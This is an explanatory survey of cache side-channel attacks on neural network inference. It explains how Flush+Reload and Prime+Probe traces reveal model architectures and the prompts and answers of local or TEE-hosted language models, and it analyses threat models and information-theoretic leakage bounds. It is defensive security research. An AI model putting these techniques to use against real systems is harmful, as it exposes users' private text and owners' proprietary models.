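# Cache-based attacks on deep learning inference: threat models, what an attacker can observe, and the limits of noise-free traces

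## Background: processor caches and how a neural network runs on them

A cache-based attack on deep learning inference uses a program to learn about a neural network running on the same machine, or about the data the network processes. The operating system prevents the attacker's program from reading the network's memory, so the program instead times its own memory accesses. Programs running on the same processor share some of its caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. Each program's activity therefore changes how quickly the others get their data. A trace is the time-ordered record of the attacker's measurements.

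The methods come from attacks on cryptography. *FLUSH+RELOAD* (Yarom and Falkner, 2014) recovered on average 96.7% of the bits of a secret key by observing a single signature or decryption. Two groups working at the same time then used such methods to try to recover the design of neural networks, in *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) and *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018). More recent work, such as *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), targets the text that people exchange with language models.

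A cache-based attack can fall short for two unrelated reasons. The secret may not have affected the cache in any way the attacker could measure, or it may have done so but errors from prefetching, scheduling and other programs hid the effect. Better measurement helps only with the second problem, by removing those errors.

### Lines, sets and levels

Main memory is slow compared with a processor core. Caches help because programs tend to reuse what they used recently. The core checks the level-1 (L1) cache first, then the larger and slower levels below it, and goes to main memory only if no cache has the data. Finding the data in a cache is called a hit, and not finding it is called a miss. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* (Liu, Yarom and colleagues) gives typical read times for Intel chips: about 4 clock cycles from the nearest cache, about 40 from the farthest, and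 more than 150 when no cache has the data.

This timing gap exists wherever there are caches. *PhotoFinish* (Hornetz, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) distinguished cached from uncached accesses on 38 processors spanning four instruction sets, without a clock, by racing two threads against each other. Removing precise timers from untrusted programs, as web browsers do, therefore does not close the channel.

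Caches move memory in fixed blocks called lines, usually of 64 bytes. Reading one byte brings in its whole line, so someone who watches lines cannot tell which of the 64 bytes the program requested. The processor divides the cache into sets, each with a fixed number of slots ("ways"), and the memory address determines which set a line goes in. The lowest six bits of the address select the byte within the line, the next few bits select the set, and the remaining bits serve as a tag that identifies the line. In a 32 KB L1 cache with 64 sets of eight slots, addresses 4,096 bytes apart fall into the same set, and loading a ninth such line evicts one of the other eight.

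The Intel Core i5-3470, which Yarom and Falkner used, has a common cache layout. Each of its four cores has its own 32 KB L1 data cache, 32 KB L1 instruction cache and 256 KB L2 cache. The four cores share a 6 MB last-level cache (LLC), which holds both instructions and data. Server chips are much bigger. In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) used Intel processors whose LLC has 28 slices of 2,048 sets each, or 57,344 sets in all. An undocumented formula assigns each address to a slice.

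Private caches hinder an attacker on another core, because accesses served by the victim's own L1 never reach the shared cache. The design of Intel processors in the early 2010s happened to remove this obstacle. Their LLC was inclusive, meaning that it held a copy of every line in the private caches, and a line evicted from the LLC was also removed from the private caches. The victim's next access to that line then had to go through the LLC, where an attacker could detect it.

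Intel's server chips since the Skylake-SP generation have a non-inclusive LLC, so a line in a private cache need not have a copy there. They also have a snoop filter, a shared directory of the lines that only private caches hold. When the processor drops an entry from this directory, it also drops the corresponding line from the private cache, which gives an attacker much of what an inclusive LLC would. Zhao and colleagues worked out these rules largely by experiment and warn that their description may contain mistakes, but they carried out one customer's attack on another on such chips in Google's cloud.

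### Flush+Reload

In most cache attacks, the attacker puts the cache into a known state, the victim runs for a while, and the attacker then checks what changed. In Flush+Reload, the attacker checks one line of memory that it shares with the victim.

Suppose the victim runs its network with TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, and the attacker wants to know when it computes a convolution, a common type of layer in image recognition. To save memory, the operating system keeps one copy of the TensorFlow library and shares it with every program that uses it. The attacker chooses a line that holds instructions from the convolution routine and flushes it, using a processor instruction that removes a line from every cache. The attacker then waits. If the victim reaches a convolution layer during the wait, its core fetches those instructions and the line returns to the cache. The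 attacker then reads the line and times the read. On the Core i5-3470, Yarom and Falkner measured 44 cycles for nearly every read from L1, including measurement overhead, and between 270 and 290 cycles for over 98% of reads from memory. They set the threshold at 120 cycles, so a read of 75 cycles would mean that the convolution routine had run since the last flush, and a read of 280 would mean that it had not. By repeating these steps for several routines at once, the attacker learns which ones ran and in what order.

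Hong and colleagues used Flush+Reload in just this way. Their attacker sends the network no queries and only watches while someone else uses it.

Flush+Reload's great strength is that it resolves a single cache line, but it requires memory shared between the attacker and the victim. Shared libraries provide this by default on ordinary operating systems. Deduplication, in which the system finds identical pages in memory and merges them, also provides it. A program that writes to a shared page gets its own copy, which protects the contents from tampering but does not prevent timing attacks.

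Sources disagree about whether public clouds use deduplication. Yan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that cloud providers widely deploy it, while Zhao and colleagues report that providers disable it between customers and that Flush+Reload does not work in public clouds. The report by Zhao and colleagues is more recent and agrees with Liu and colleagues, who found in 2015 that vendors of virtualisation software advised against sharing memory between virtual machines and that no provider was known to ignore this advice.

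### Prime+Probe

Prime+Probe requires a shared cache but not shared memory. The attacker fills a cache set with their own data and later checks whether any of it has been evicted.

In this example, the L1 cache again has 64 sets of eight slots, and the attacker's program runs on the same physical core as the victim. Many processors allow this because one core can run two programs at once. The attacker primes set 20 by loading eight lines that all belong to it. The victim then reads a table entry whose address also falls into set 20, and the processor evicts one of the attacker's lines to make room. When the attacker reads the eight lines again, at least one of them is slow, and the attacker concludes that the victim used set 20. If the victim had not used that set, all eight reads would have been fast. In Flush+Reload, by contrast, a fast access reveals the victim's activity. Since the probe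 reloads all eight lines, it also primes the set for the next round.

Prime+Probe shows the attacker only which cache set the victim accessed. If the victim's table occupies 64 MB, 16,384 of its lines fall into set 20, and an access to any of them produces the same measurement, as does the victim's access to any other memory that shares the set. Gruss and Czerny (2025), in *Side-Channel Security*, a lecture course at Graz University of Technology, present the choice between the two techniques as a trade-off in which Flush+Reload gives finer resolution and Prime+Probe requires fewer conditions.

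On the LLC, the attacker can work from a different core than the victim, but the attack needs more preparation. An address's set depends on its physical address, which the operating system hides, so the attacker must find by trial which of the available addresses map to the same set. Zhao and colleagues reduced this preparation to an average of 2.4 minutes for all 57,344 sets of a busy cloud server. Liu and colleagues estimate that each probe also takes roughly ten times as long as on L1, because the sets have more slots and every access is slower. The attacker may therefore see two closely spaced events as one.

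Both techniques assume that the attacker runs an ordinary program without special privileges. An attacker who controls the operating system can observe the victim far more precisely, by interrupting it after every instruction or by manipulating its page tables.

### From layers to library calls

A neural network is a series of layers that each turn one block of numbers into another. During training, developers adjust the numbers inside the layers, called weights. During inference, the finished network processes new inputs with its weights fixed. A small image classifier might apply a convolution, set all negative values to zero, shrink the result by pooling (keeping, say, the largest value in each small square), and end with a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. Many networks also contain shortcuts that carry one layer's output directly to a later layer, skipping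 those in between. *ZKCache* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a model as a graph in which each node is an operation with its settings, such as filter size, and the edges show where each result goes.

Developers rarely write their own code for these operations. A framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch works through the graph and calls an existing routine for each operation. For heavy arithmetic, the routine usually calls a specialised mathematical library. PyTorch has an internal library named ATen for its operations and can use Intel's MKL and MKL-DNN libraries to speed them up, according to PyTorch's *CPU threading and TorchScript inference*. OpenBLAS is a well-known open-source alternative.

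Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication. The standard library routine for it is GEMM, for general matrix multiplication, which computes

C ← αAB + βC

where A has m rows and k columns, B has k rows and n columns, and α and β are scaling factors. A fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs, applied to a batch of 32 examples, multiplies a 32 × 512 matrix of inputs by a 512 × 10 matrix of weights. Convolution does not look like matrix multiplication, but a program can make it so by copying each patch of the image under the filter into a column of a new matrix. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, fit the same mould. Carneiro, Alvarenga and colleagues (2026), in *LP-GEMM*, wrote the inference code for Meta's Llama 3.2 with GEMM calls for its matrix products.

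Fast GEMM routines split the matrices into blocks that fit in the caches, then repeatedly copy a block into a compact buffer and run a small inner routine on it. Larger matrices need more repetitions, so the number of repetitions within a library call reflects the layer's size. The sequence of calls follows the order of the layers.

A language model adds some steps around the layers. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A tokeniser on the processor converts the user's text into these numbers. The model then fetches an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it, from a large table with one row per token. The embedding for token 4,217, for example, is in row 4,217. The embeddings pass through a stack of transformer layers, and the model uses the result to pick one new token. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems*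 (Pan and Li, 2025) distinguishes two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and feeds each new token back in as input, which means looking it up in the embedding table too. This is standard, though *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) makes an exception for diffusion models and similar designs. A detokeniser uses another table to convert each output number back into text, usually straight away so that the user can read along.

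In 2018, Yan and colleagues wrote that inference generally runs on ordinary processors. Large language models now mostly run on graphics processors, which have their own caches. But as Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) note in *Detokenization Leaks*, the main processor still converts numbers to text, and many programs for running models at home also do the embedding lookup there.

### Architecture, weights and inputs

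Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, sort the secrets an attack could expose into three kinds. The architecture is the types, sizes and connections of the layers. The weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them. The inputs are whatever users give the network, and for a language model it makes sense to include the generated answer in this group.

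Architecture, weights and inputs affect memory access differently. Architecture determines which routines run, how often, and on how much data. Changing a weight's value normally affects none of these, since a multiplication routine reads the same addresses whether the weight is 0.3 or 0.7. Deng and colleagues give this as the reason their attack recovers a model's architecture but not its weights. However, some programs save time by skipping multiplications by zero, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that used the resulting time differences to predict a network's classifications. Inputs leak most directly when a value determines an address, as when a token's number selects a row of the embedding table. With embeddings of 4,096 two-byte numbers, each row fills 128 cache lines, which is more than enough for Flush+Reload to distinguish rows.

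Companies guard architectures because good ones take a long time to find. Developers train many candidate networks on the same data and compare them, and each candidate can take hours or days to train. A thief who learns the chosen design can skip this search but still has to obtain the weights or train new ones. Some services sell access to a model while hiding its design. Deng and colleagues studied systems that also supply a mathematical proof that the hidden model produced a given answer. They recovered much of the design from cache activity while the system generated the proof.

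A network's architecture is also a starting point for other attacks. In model extraction, the attacker sends a network many queries and trains a copy on its outputs. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Yan and colleagues reviewed published attacks of both kinds and found that they start from a known architecture. Hong and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a malware detector, which they did not carry out. A harmless-looking browser extension observes the detector's cache activity, and its author reconstructs the architecture, trains a stand-in on public data, and tests malware against the stand-in until something gets through. An attacker might prefer this to querying the real detector, which never receives a suspicious series of files.

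When someone runs a freely available model on a personal computer, the architecture and weights are public, but the text the model processes may be private. According to Gao and colleagues, people choose local models for confidential emails, personal problems and financial questions to avoid sending them to a company's servers. Weiss and colleagues add the example of software agents, which run for long periods with access to files, passwords and private messages. Running the model locally keeps the text off the internet, but every other program on the computer still shares a processor with the model.

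## Threat models and the assumption of a perfect attacker

A threat model defines what an attacker can do, knows in advance and wants to learn. Results from one threat model may not hold under another. Intel SGX, for example, runs sensitive code in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. Enclaves do not share memory pages with other programs, so Flush+Reload does not work against them. Interrupting the victim after every instruction does work, but only for an attacker who controls the operating system.

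### What a threat model specifies

Threat models differ in where the attacker's code runs. Weiss and colleagues run theirs as an ordinary program on the same physical core as the victim, where the two share an L1 cache. Consumer processors commonly let a core run two programs at once by default, and turning this off can reduce performance by 25% to 35%. *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes an attacker who rents a virtual machine on the victim's host and shares only the last-level cache (LLC) with the victim.

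Other attackers control the host's operating system or its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The victim then relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware isolation meant to protect a program even from the machine's operator. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong et al., 2026) attacks networks inside SGX enclaves. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople et al., 2018) does the same and also considers an attacker who taps the connection between processor and memory. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park et al., 2026) and *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) examine Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine from its host.

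Attackers without such control need another way to run code on the machine. Yan and colleagues point out that some cloud services let customers upload their own machine-learning code, so the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines cannot distinguish an attacker's job from a legitimate one. On a personal computer, Gao and colleagues expect the attacker to hide the spying code in a useful application and publish it in an app store.

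Some attacks also require shared memory. The attack by Weiss and colleagues needs only shared library code. The attack by Gao and colleagues needs shared data, which the attacker gets by opening the model file the victim is using and mapping it into the attacker's own memory. DeepCache, which Mohammadi and colleagues summarise, requires neither. It uses Prime+Probe and compares the traces with a reference database of known layers.

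Nearly all of these attackers know which software the victim runs and study their own copy beforehand. Some know much more. Grover and colleagues give the attacker the complete architecture, because their attacker is trying to recover the input. Jo and colleagues assume the attacker has all of the base model's weights but not those of any adapter, a small set of private weights that customises a public model.

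An attacker who can query the victim can submit known inputs and record the trace each one produces. Jo and colleagues compared earlier attacks that recover text from language models and found that each needed either queries or a copy of the weights. The attacker has to learn what a given token looks like in a trace, and either one makes that possible.

The number of inferences matters because repetition removes noise. An architecture stays the same from one inference to the next, so an attacker can average many traces of it. Park and colleagues do this, while Hong and colleagues needed only one trace in both their 2018 and 2020 attacks. A user's prompt is usually a single-shot secret, which the model processes once, so the attacker has no second trace from which to recover anything that noise hides in the first.

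The table compares the main attacks on these points. A dash marks a point that the published threat model or summary leaves open.

| Attack | Attacker's position | Memory shared with the victim | Prior knowledge | Queries to the victim | Inferences observed | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues (Cache Telepathy) | Ordinary program on the same chip | Library code for Flush+Reload; none for Prime+Probe | Framework and matrix library | To label data for testing candidate designs | – | Architecture |
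| Hong and colleagues, 2018 (DeepRecon) | Ordinary program on the same machine | Framework code | Framework | None | One | Architecture |
| Hong and colleagues, 2020 | Virtual machine or container on the same host | Framework code | Framework version; for automatically designed networks, the range of designs searched | None | One | Architecture, including layer sizes |
| DeepCache, in Mohammadi and colleagues | Another customer of a shared cloud | None | Reference database of layers | – | – | Architecture |
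| Park and colleagues | Host system, against SGX | None | Library version and the program's binary | Yes, repeatedly | Several, averaged | Architecture |
| Grover and colleagues | Host system or memory bus, against SGX | None | Architecture | Yes, with labelled inputs | One per secret input | Class of the input |
| Gao and colleagues | Ordinary program on the same computer | Model file | Layout of the model file | None | One per conversation turn | Prompt and answer |
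| Weiss and colleagues | Ordinary program on the same core | Tokeniser code | Tokeniser library, which the attacker can find by trial | Yes, to learn the traces of known text | One per answer | Answer |
| Hornetz and colleagues (TDXRay) | Host system, against TDX | None | No weights | Yes, to locate the tokeniser's table | – | Prompt and answer |
| Jo and colleagues | Host system, against TDX | None | Base model's weights | None | One per text | Prompt and answer |

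### Observation functions

Measurement errors depend on the processor, how busy it is and the attacker's skill. Researchers can assume an attacker who makes no errors to separate what an inference leaks from how well someone measures it. They must then specify what this attacker measures. An observation function does this by taking a complete execution of a program and returning the features that appear in the trace, merging or dropping the rest. The perfect attacker receives the function's exact output.

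Doychev and Köpf (2016), in *Rigorous Analysis of Software Countermeasures against Cache Attacks*, define a family of such functions for programs in general. Suppose an execution accesses the memory addresses a₀, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁ in that order. An observer who can only distinguish blocks of 2ᵇ bytes loses the lowest b bits of each address and sees

view = ⌊a₀/2ᵇ⌋, ⌊a₁/2ᵇ⌋, …, ⌊aₖ₋₁/2ᵇ⌋

With b = 0 the observer sees every address in full. With b = 6 they see 64-byte cache lines, and with b = 12 they see pages of 4,096 bytes. If a program accesses addresses 4,100, 4,160, 4,170 and 8,200, an observer with b = 6 sees line numbers 64, 65, 65 and 128, and one with b = 12 sees page numbers 1, 1, 1 and 2.

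Doychev and Köpf also define versions that merge immediate repeats, which would turn these traces into 64, 65, 128 and into 1, 2. The first access to a line may be slow enough to notice, while further accesses are fast and harder to count.

Other observation functions discard more information. One in *Quantifying the Information Leak in Cache Attacks through Symbolic Execution* (2016) reveals only the total number of cache misses, not the order of events. *Validation of Abstract Side-Channel Models for Computer Architectures* (2020) treats two executions as indistinguishable if they modify the same cache sets. It ignores running time because it assumes the victim's program has been adjusted to run in constant time.

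Research on neural networks uses three versions of the perfect attacker. The first receives the exact sequence of function calls, such as convolution, bias, activation and pooling, which is an error-free version of what Hong and colleagues measured in 2018. The second receives the full memory address trace, which Grover and colleagues assume is available to someone tapping the memory bus. The third receives the exact page trace, which a host system can obtain by blocking pages and recording which ones the victim tries to use. Jo and colleagues use this method, called a controlled channel.

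The full address trace contains both the call sequence and the page trace, provided the attacker knows where the library's code is loaded in memory. A page trace can merge calls that a call sequence keeps apart, because two functions may lie on the same page. But a page trace also covers data, such as a language model's embedding table, which a call sequence does not. If each row of that table takes up 8,192 bytes, it fills two pages, and an exact page trace identifies the token. If each row takes up 1,024 bytes, four tokens share every page, but an attacker who sees full addresses can still tell them apart.

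Whether an inference reveals a secret can thus depend on the observation function. Many networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the version that Grover and colleagues studied, the program writes to memory only when it has a number to replace, so the address trace depends on the image being classified. The call sequence shows that a ReLU ran, but it is the same for every image.

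### The information bound

Information theory can express how much a trace reveals. Let S be the secret, O the exact observation and T the noisy trace that a real attacker records. The entropy of S,

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

measures the attacker's initial uncertainty in bits. Sixteen equally likely possibilities give 4 bits. The mutual information I(S;O) = H(S) − H(S|O) is the average amount by which seeing O reduces that uncertainty. If T depends on the secret only through O, with noise added on the way, then

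I(S;T) ≤ I(S;O) ≤ H(O).

The first inequality holds because noise and later processing cannot add information about S that O did not contain. The second holds because an observation cannot reduce uncertainty about S by more than its own entropy. For example, a call sequence that is always the same has zero entropy, so it provides no information about S.

Suppose the victim runs one of sixteen equally likely networks. Each has one to four convolution layers, all with the same number of filters (32, 64, 128 or 256). The exact call sequence O reveals the number of layers but not the number of filters, so it has four equally likely values, and H(O) and I(S;O) are both 2 bits. If interference ruins half of all traces, and the attacker can tell which ones, a single trace provides 1 bit on average. By watching more inferences, the attacker can get close to 2 bits. Four candidate networks will still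 remain, because they all produce the same O and removing noise cannot distinguish them.

When several tokens match the same trace, an attacker may be able to tell them apart using other evidence. Jo and colleagues choose the token to which the language model itself assigns the highest probability of coming next. The bound limits only what the trace adds to the attacker's knowledge, and an attacker who starts with good guesses may need little more. *AIRAVATA* (Duddu and Rao, 2019) similarly treats model theft as a reduction in entropy to which several attacks can contribute. An attacker who can query a network as well as observe its cache has a second source of information that a bound on the cache trace does not cover.

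Mutual information also has a weakness as a measure of risk. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) objects that it is an average, which suits a channel that people use many times but not an attacker who gets a single observation. If a 128-bit key leaks completely in one run out of a thousand and not at all in the others, the mutual information is only 0.128 bits, yet one user in a thousand loses the whole key.

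Maximal leakage, a stricter measure, reflects how much an observation can improve the attacker's chance of correctly guessing something about the secret. For this key it is about 118 bits. According to *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020), mutual information can be arbitrarily many times smaller than maximal leakage, but it remains an open question whether maximal leakage is too cautious in practice.

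Doychev and Köpf measure leakage with a count instead of an average. The leakage in bits is the logarithm of the number of different observations the secret could produce. This number also limits the chance of guessing the secret in one attempt. In the example with sixteen networks, there are four possible observations, so the attacker guesses correctly at most 4/16 of the time. For single-shot secrets such as prompts, this limit is more informative than an average.

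### Perfect relative to what?

The bound fails if the real trace contains something that the observation function leaves out. Hong and colleagues' 2020 paper provides an example in ToyNet, a small network they built to demonstrate their attack. An exact call sequence for ToyNet would be convolution, batch normalisation, convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, addition. The two convolutions have different settings, but they look identical in the sequence.

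Hong and colleagues also recorded roughly when each operation began. The first convolution took about 2 million clock cycles and the second about 3.7 million. Computation time grows with the number of multiplications, so the attacker can compare these times with earlier measurements of layers of known size and rule out settings that do not fit. An attacker with rough timings can therefore learn something about layer sizes that a "perfect" attacker, who has an error-free call sequence but no timings, cannot.

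This does not contradict the inequality, which holds only when all information from S to T passes through O. The timings give T information about S that does not come through O. If O includes the exact start time of each call, the bound applies again, with a larger value. A claim that a perfect attacker cannot learn some secret therefore depends on O including everything real attackers can measure.

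Software that is secure against one attacker can be vulnerable to another who observes finer detail. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, protected a table of secret-dependent values by interleaving their bytes, so that every lookup touched the same cache lines in the same order. Doychev and Köpf confirmed that version 1.0.2f was secure against an attacker who sees only cache lines. But some processors divide each line into smaller banks, and an attack called CacheBleed could distinguish lookups within a line by measuring delays when two programs used the same bank. Doychev and Köpf proved that the revised method in the next version, 1.0.2g, was secure even against an attacker who sees every address.

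### What the assumption can establish

The assumption of a perfect attacker is most useful for upper bounds. Doychev and Köpf's analysis examines a program's executable code and counts the observations the program could produce, overcounting where an exact count isn't possible. If it finds only one possible observation, the program leaks nothing to the modeled attacker, however fast the processor is or however long the attacker keeps trying. For larger programs, *CacheQL* (2022) uses neural networks to estimate the mutual information between cache traces and secrets such as keys or private images, even when the traces vary between runs.

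Assuming a perfect attacker is also a demanding test of defences. A defence that makes O the same for every secret will still work if the attacker's measurements improve, but one that only adds noise to T may fail when the attacker collects more traces or buys better equipment.

Upper bounds do not show that an attack is practical. A large I(S;O) means that the exact observation contains the information. A real attacker can still fail where a perfect one would recover everything, because a real attacker has to get onto the machine, find the right cache sets and measure them quickly enough. Gao and colleagues found that standard Flush+Reload was no longer precise enough on Intel's recent Raptor Lake processors, and they had to work around the prefetchers, which load data before a program requests it. Weiss and colleagues describe the signal from a single token as weak, because converting the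 token to text touches only a small part of the cache and different tokens often touch the same sets.

### Where the assumptions hold today

The assumptions of 2018 hold only partly on shared cloud processors. Customers still share processors, so Prime+Probe remains possible, but the 2020 attack by Hong and colleagues does not work across virtual machines without merged memory between customers. Park and colleagues argue that non-inclusive LLCs also limit the older attacks on neural networks. The attack by Zhao and colleagues in Google's cloud succeeded despite such a cache, though against a cryptographic program, so these caches make attacks harder but do not prevent them.

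A company that serves a large language model may have whole machines of graphics processors or other accelerators to itself. No other customer's code runs on the main processors of these single-tenant clusters, which removes the usual route to co-location, but outsiders can still send queries. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes how the software that serves language models speeds up responses by sharing stored results between users, and how response times can then expose one user's prompt to another. These software caches are separate from the processor's caches, and an attacker needs no code on the machine to exploit them. A threat model that assumes a perfect observer of the processor cache therefore does not fit this attack.

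The remaining attacker either operates the machines or has broken in and taken control of them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design guide for keeping user data and models secret from such an attacker. Anthropic was still researching and building this technology, according to its announcement of the guide, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*.

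In one of the guide's designs, the main processor passes encrypted data that it cannot read to a TEE inside the accelerator, so the processor's caches should reveal little about the content. In another, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the data first, so any work it does on the text, such as tokenisation, can leave traces in the cache. A simpler design attaches an ordinary accelerator to the processor's TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this design may be vulnerable to some side-channel attacks because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

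Local language models come closest to meeting the assumptions of the unprivileged attacks. They share the processor and library code with other programs, and many local model servers accept prompts from any program on the machine, so the attacker can make queries. The other conditions are in dispute. Weiss and colleagues consider none of the requirements of earlier attacks universal and some, such as access to shared model data, rare. Gao and colleagues maintain that the main local frameworks do the embedding lookup on the processor by default. An attacker who can run code on someone's computer may have easier options, since a program running under the user's account can often read their files directly. Cache attacks matter most when the operating system blocks that access or the text is never saved to a file.

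Confidential virtual machines, such as those protected by Intel TDX, face the strongest attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the trusted execution environment. Yet they list cache attacks under flaws in the hardware's isolation, which they group with other risks that come with the underlying products. They note that some of these risks may be out of scope, and recommend watching for newly disclosed vulnerabilities and installing patches promptly.

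Patches for this problem may not arrive. Intel responded to *TDXRay* (2026) in April 2026, describing the attack as relying on "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources and saying that software inside the TEE could mitigate it. Hornetz and colleagues find that most deployments exclude such side channels from their threat model. This leaves the problem to application developers, who lack practical tools for measuring what their programs leak.

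A host can also come close to a perfect attacker in practice. Intel updated TDX to stop every known method of single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the victim after each instruction. *TDXploit* then exploited a flaw in that protection to single-step correctly more than 99.99% of the time. Timings are less reliable than the order of events. Park and colleagues single-step SGX enclaves and time each instruction. They report that the same instruction can take a different time on each run, and that an interrupt sometimes arrives after several instructions or none. It is realistic to assume that a malicious host can get an exact page trace, but not that it can get exact instruction timings.

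## Which layer operations appear in the cache and which do not

DeepRecon, an attack Hong and colleagues published in 2018, records the sequence of functions that a machine-learning framework calls during an inference. This sequence gives the type and order of most layers, but some parts of the network never appear in it. An attacker could see some of these parts by watching different code, but others don't affect the cache, so even an error-free trace would not contain them.

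### Watching the framework's functions

The attacker prepares by reading the source code of TensorFlow, the framework the victim uses, to find functions that run once for each operation of a given type. Hong and colleagues chose eight functions, one each for convolution, fully connected layers, ReLU, max pooling, average pooling, softmax, merges and bias operations. Softmax turns a network's final scores into probabilities, merges combine the outputs of two paths through the network, and bias operations add learned constants to a layer's outputs.

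The attacker also separates one inference from the next by watching a function that runs at the start of each query, and counts the layers the owner is updating by watching a function that runs only during training.

The attacker's program applies Flush+Reload to one line of code from each function. By the end of the query, the attacker has a list of operations, such as convolution, bias, ReLU, convolution, bias, ReLU, max pooling.

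To work out the network's design from this list, the attacker needs to know how people usually build image networks. VGG16, for example, consists of blocks of convolutions separated by max pooling. Hong and colleagues split its trace at the pooling operations and counted two, two, three, three and three convolutions, followed by three fully connected layers. The trace had no errors, but it matched both VGG configurations C and D. These differ only in the filter size of three convolutions, 1 × 1 in C and 3 × 3 in D, and filter size doesn't affect the call sequence.

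ResNet50 also has shortcuts, and each of its blocks ends in a merge. The attacker counts the convolutions before each merge. Four mean that the shortcut has a convolution of its own, and three mean that it carries the data unchanged. Hong and colleagues recognised the network from a single query, despite a few errors in the trace, because they knew what a ResNet should look like. The method's main limitation is that it depends on such knowledge. In their 2020 paper, Hong and colleagues wrote that DeepRecon requires the attacker to know the target's architecture family and so cannot steal a novel design.

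### Accuracy on thirteen networks

Hong and colleagues tested DeepRecon on 13 image networks, using a machine with an Intel i7-4600M processor. They recorded ten separate queries to each network and averaged the counts, then did the same for ten consecutive queries. For VGG19, which has 62 operations of the eight types, the averages were off by a total of 1.1 for separate queries and 2.3 for consecutive ones. For ResNet50, which has 173 by the paper's count, the totals were 2.3 and 2.9. The paper's text gives slightly higher totals, 2.6 for VGG19 and 3.1 for ResNet50.

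These numbers may make individual traces look somewhat cleaner than they are. The totals compare average counts with the true counts, so a ReLU missed in one query can cancel out an extra ReLU in another. The totals also don't measure whether the operations are in the right order.

Results for some of the other networks were much worse, as the averages for separate queries show:

| Network | Convolutions: true / observed | ReLUs: true / observed | Merges: true / observed |
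|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 16 / 16.2 | 18 / 18 | 0 / 0.6 |
| ResNet50 | 53 / 54.7 | 49 / 48.9 | 16 / 15.9 |
| ResNet101 | 101 / 106.9 | 97 / 96.9 | 32 / 98.7 |
| ResNet152 | 155 / 164.3 | 150 / 150.7 | 50 / 151.7 |
| DenseNet201 | 200 / 203.1 | 201 / 199.6 | 98 / 99.0 |
| InceptionV3 | 94 / 86.9 | 76 / 62.9 | 15 / 14.7 |

The merge counts for ResNet101 and ResNet152 are about three times too high, and the consecutive queries gave exactly the same averages, so random interference probably isn't the cause. More likely, the line of code the attacker watched for merges also runs during some other operation in these networks. If so, a perfect attacker using the same probe would overcount too.

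### Identifying a known network

An attacker can identify which published network a victim uses even from incorrect counts, as long as each network produces consistent ones. Hong and colleagues recorded 50 traces of each of the 13 networks and trained decision trees to name the network from the eight counts. In five-fold cross-validation, the best tree was right every time and the average accuracy was 90.5%. When the trees only had to name the network's family, such as VGG or ResNet, the best accuracy was again 100% and the average was 99.4%. For telling members of one family apart, average accuracies ranged from 98.7% to 100%.

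The most informative counts were those of ReLUs, merges and convolutions. All 13 networks have different numbers of convolutions, so an exact count of convolutions alone would identify any of them. If the networks are equally likely, identifying one gives log₂ 13, or about 3.7, bits of information. But the trees choose from a fixed list, so they would misidentify any network that isn't on it.

Identifying a victim's network can give an attacker most of its weights, because many developers start from a published network and retrain only its last few layers. The attacker can download the published weights without measuring any of them. If the attacker also observed the retraining, the number of updated layers shows which layers still have their published weights.

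### What the call sequence leaves out

If changing a property of a network would leave every memory access the same, no cache attack can detect that property, however precise its measurements. Other properties affect memory accesses, but not the ones that DeepRecon monitors.

The cache trace does not reveal layer size because TensorFlow calls the convolution function once per layer, whether the layer has 3 filters or 300. An attacker can recover sizes by monitoring the loops inside the mathematical library, but Hong and colleagues note that this works only when the multiplication runs on the CPU.

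The start of a branch is harder to see. When a network has a shortcut, the program keeps a layer's output until a later merge needs it. In the code for ToyNet, the small network from Hong and colleagues' 2020 paper, this means giving the output a second name, which involves no calculation and so no function to monitor. Hong and colleagues could see where each branch ended but had to infer where it began by listing candidate graphs and eliminating those that did not fit. But the merge reads the saved output from memory, so an attacker who sees every data address could trace that output to the layer that wrote it.

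A dropout layer sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, to stop the network from relying too heavily on any one value. During inference it returns its input unchanged, according to PyTorch's *Dropout* documentation. *Dropout internal implementation*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, quotes the code, which checks whether the network is in training and, if not, returns immediately. A probe at the start of this function could therefore still detect the call, unless the developer removed the layer before deployment. An attacker cannot, even in principle, observe the dropout rate, which is the share of values set to zero, because inference runs identically at a rate of 0.2 or 0.5. The attacker can copy the working network without knowing the rate but would have to guess it to repeat the training.

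DeepRecon has no probes for operations that rearrange data, such as transposing a matrix or slicing out part of it. The omission was a choice, since Hong and colleagues monitored PyTorch's functions for both in 2020, along with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values. For TensorFlow, they also added a probe for depthwise convolution, in which each filter processes a single channel of the image. DeepRecon's lack of this probe probably explains why its reference count for MobileNetV1, a network that alternates depthwise and ordinary convolutions, has 27 ReLUs but only 15 convolutions.

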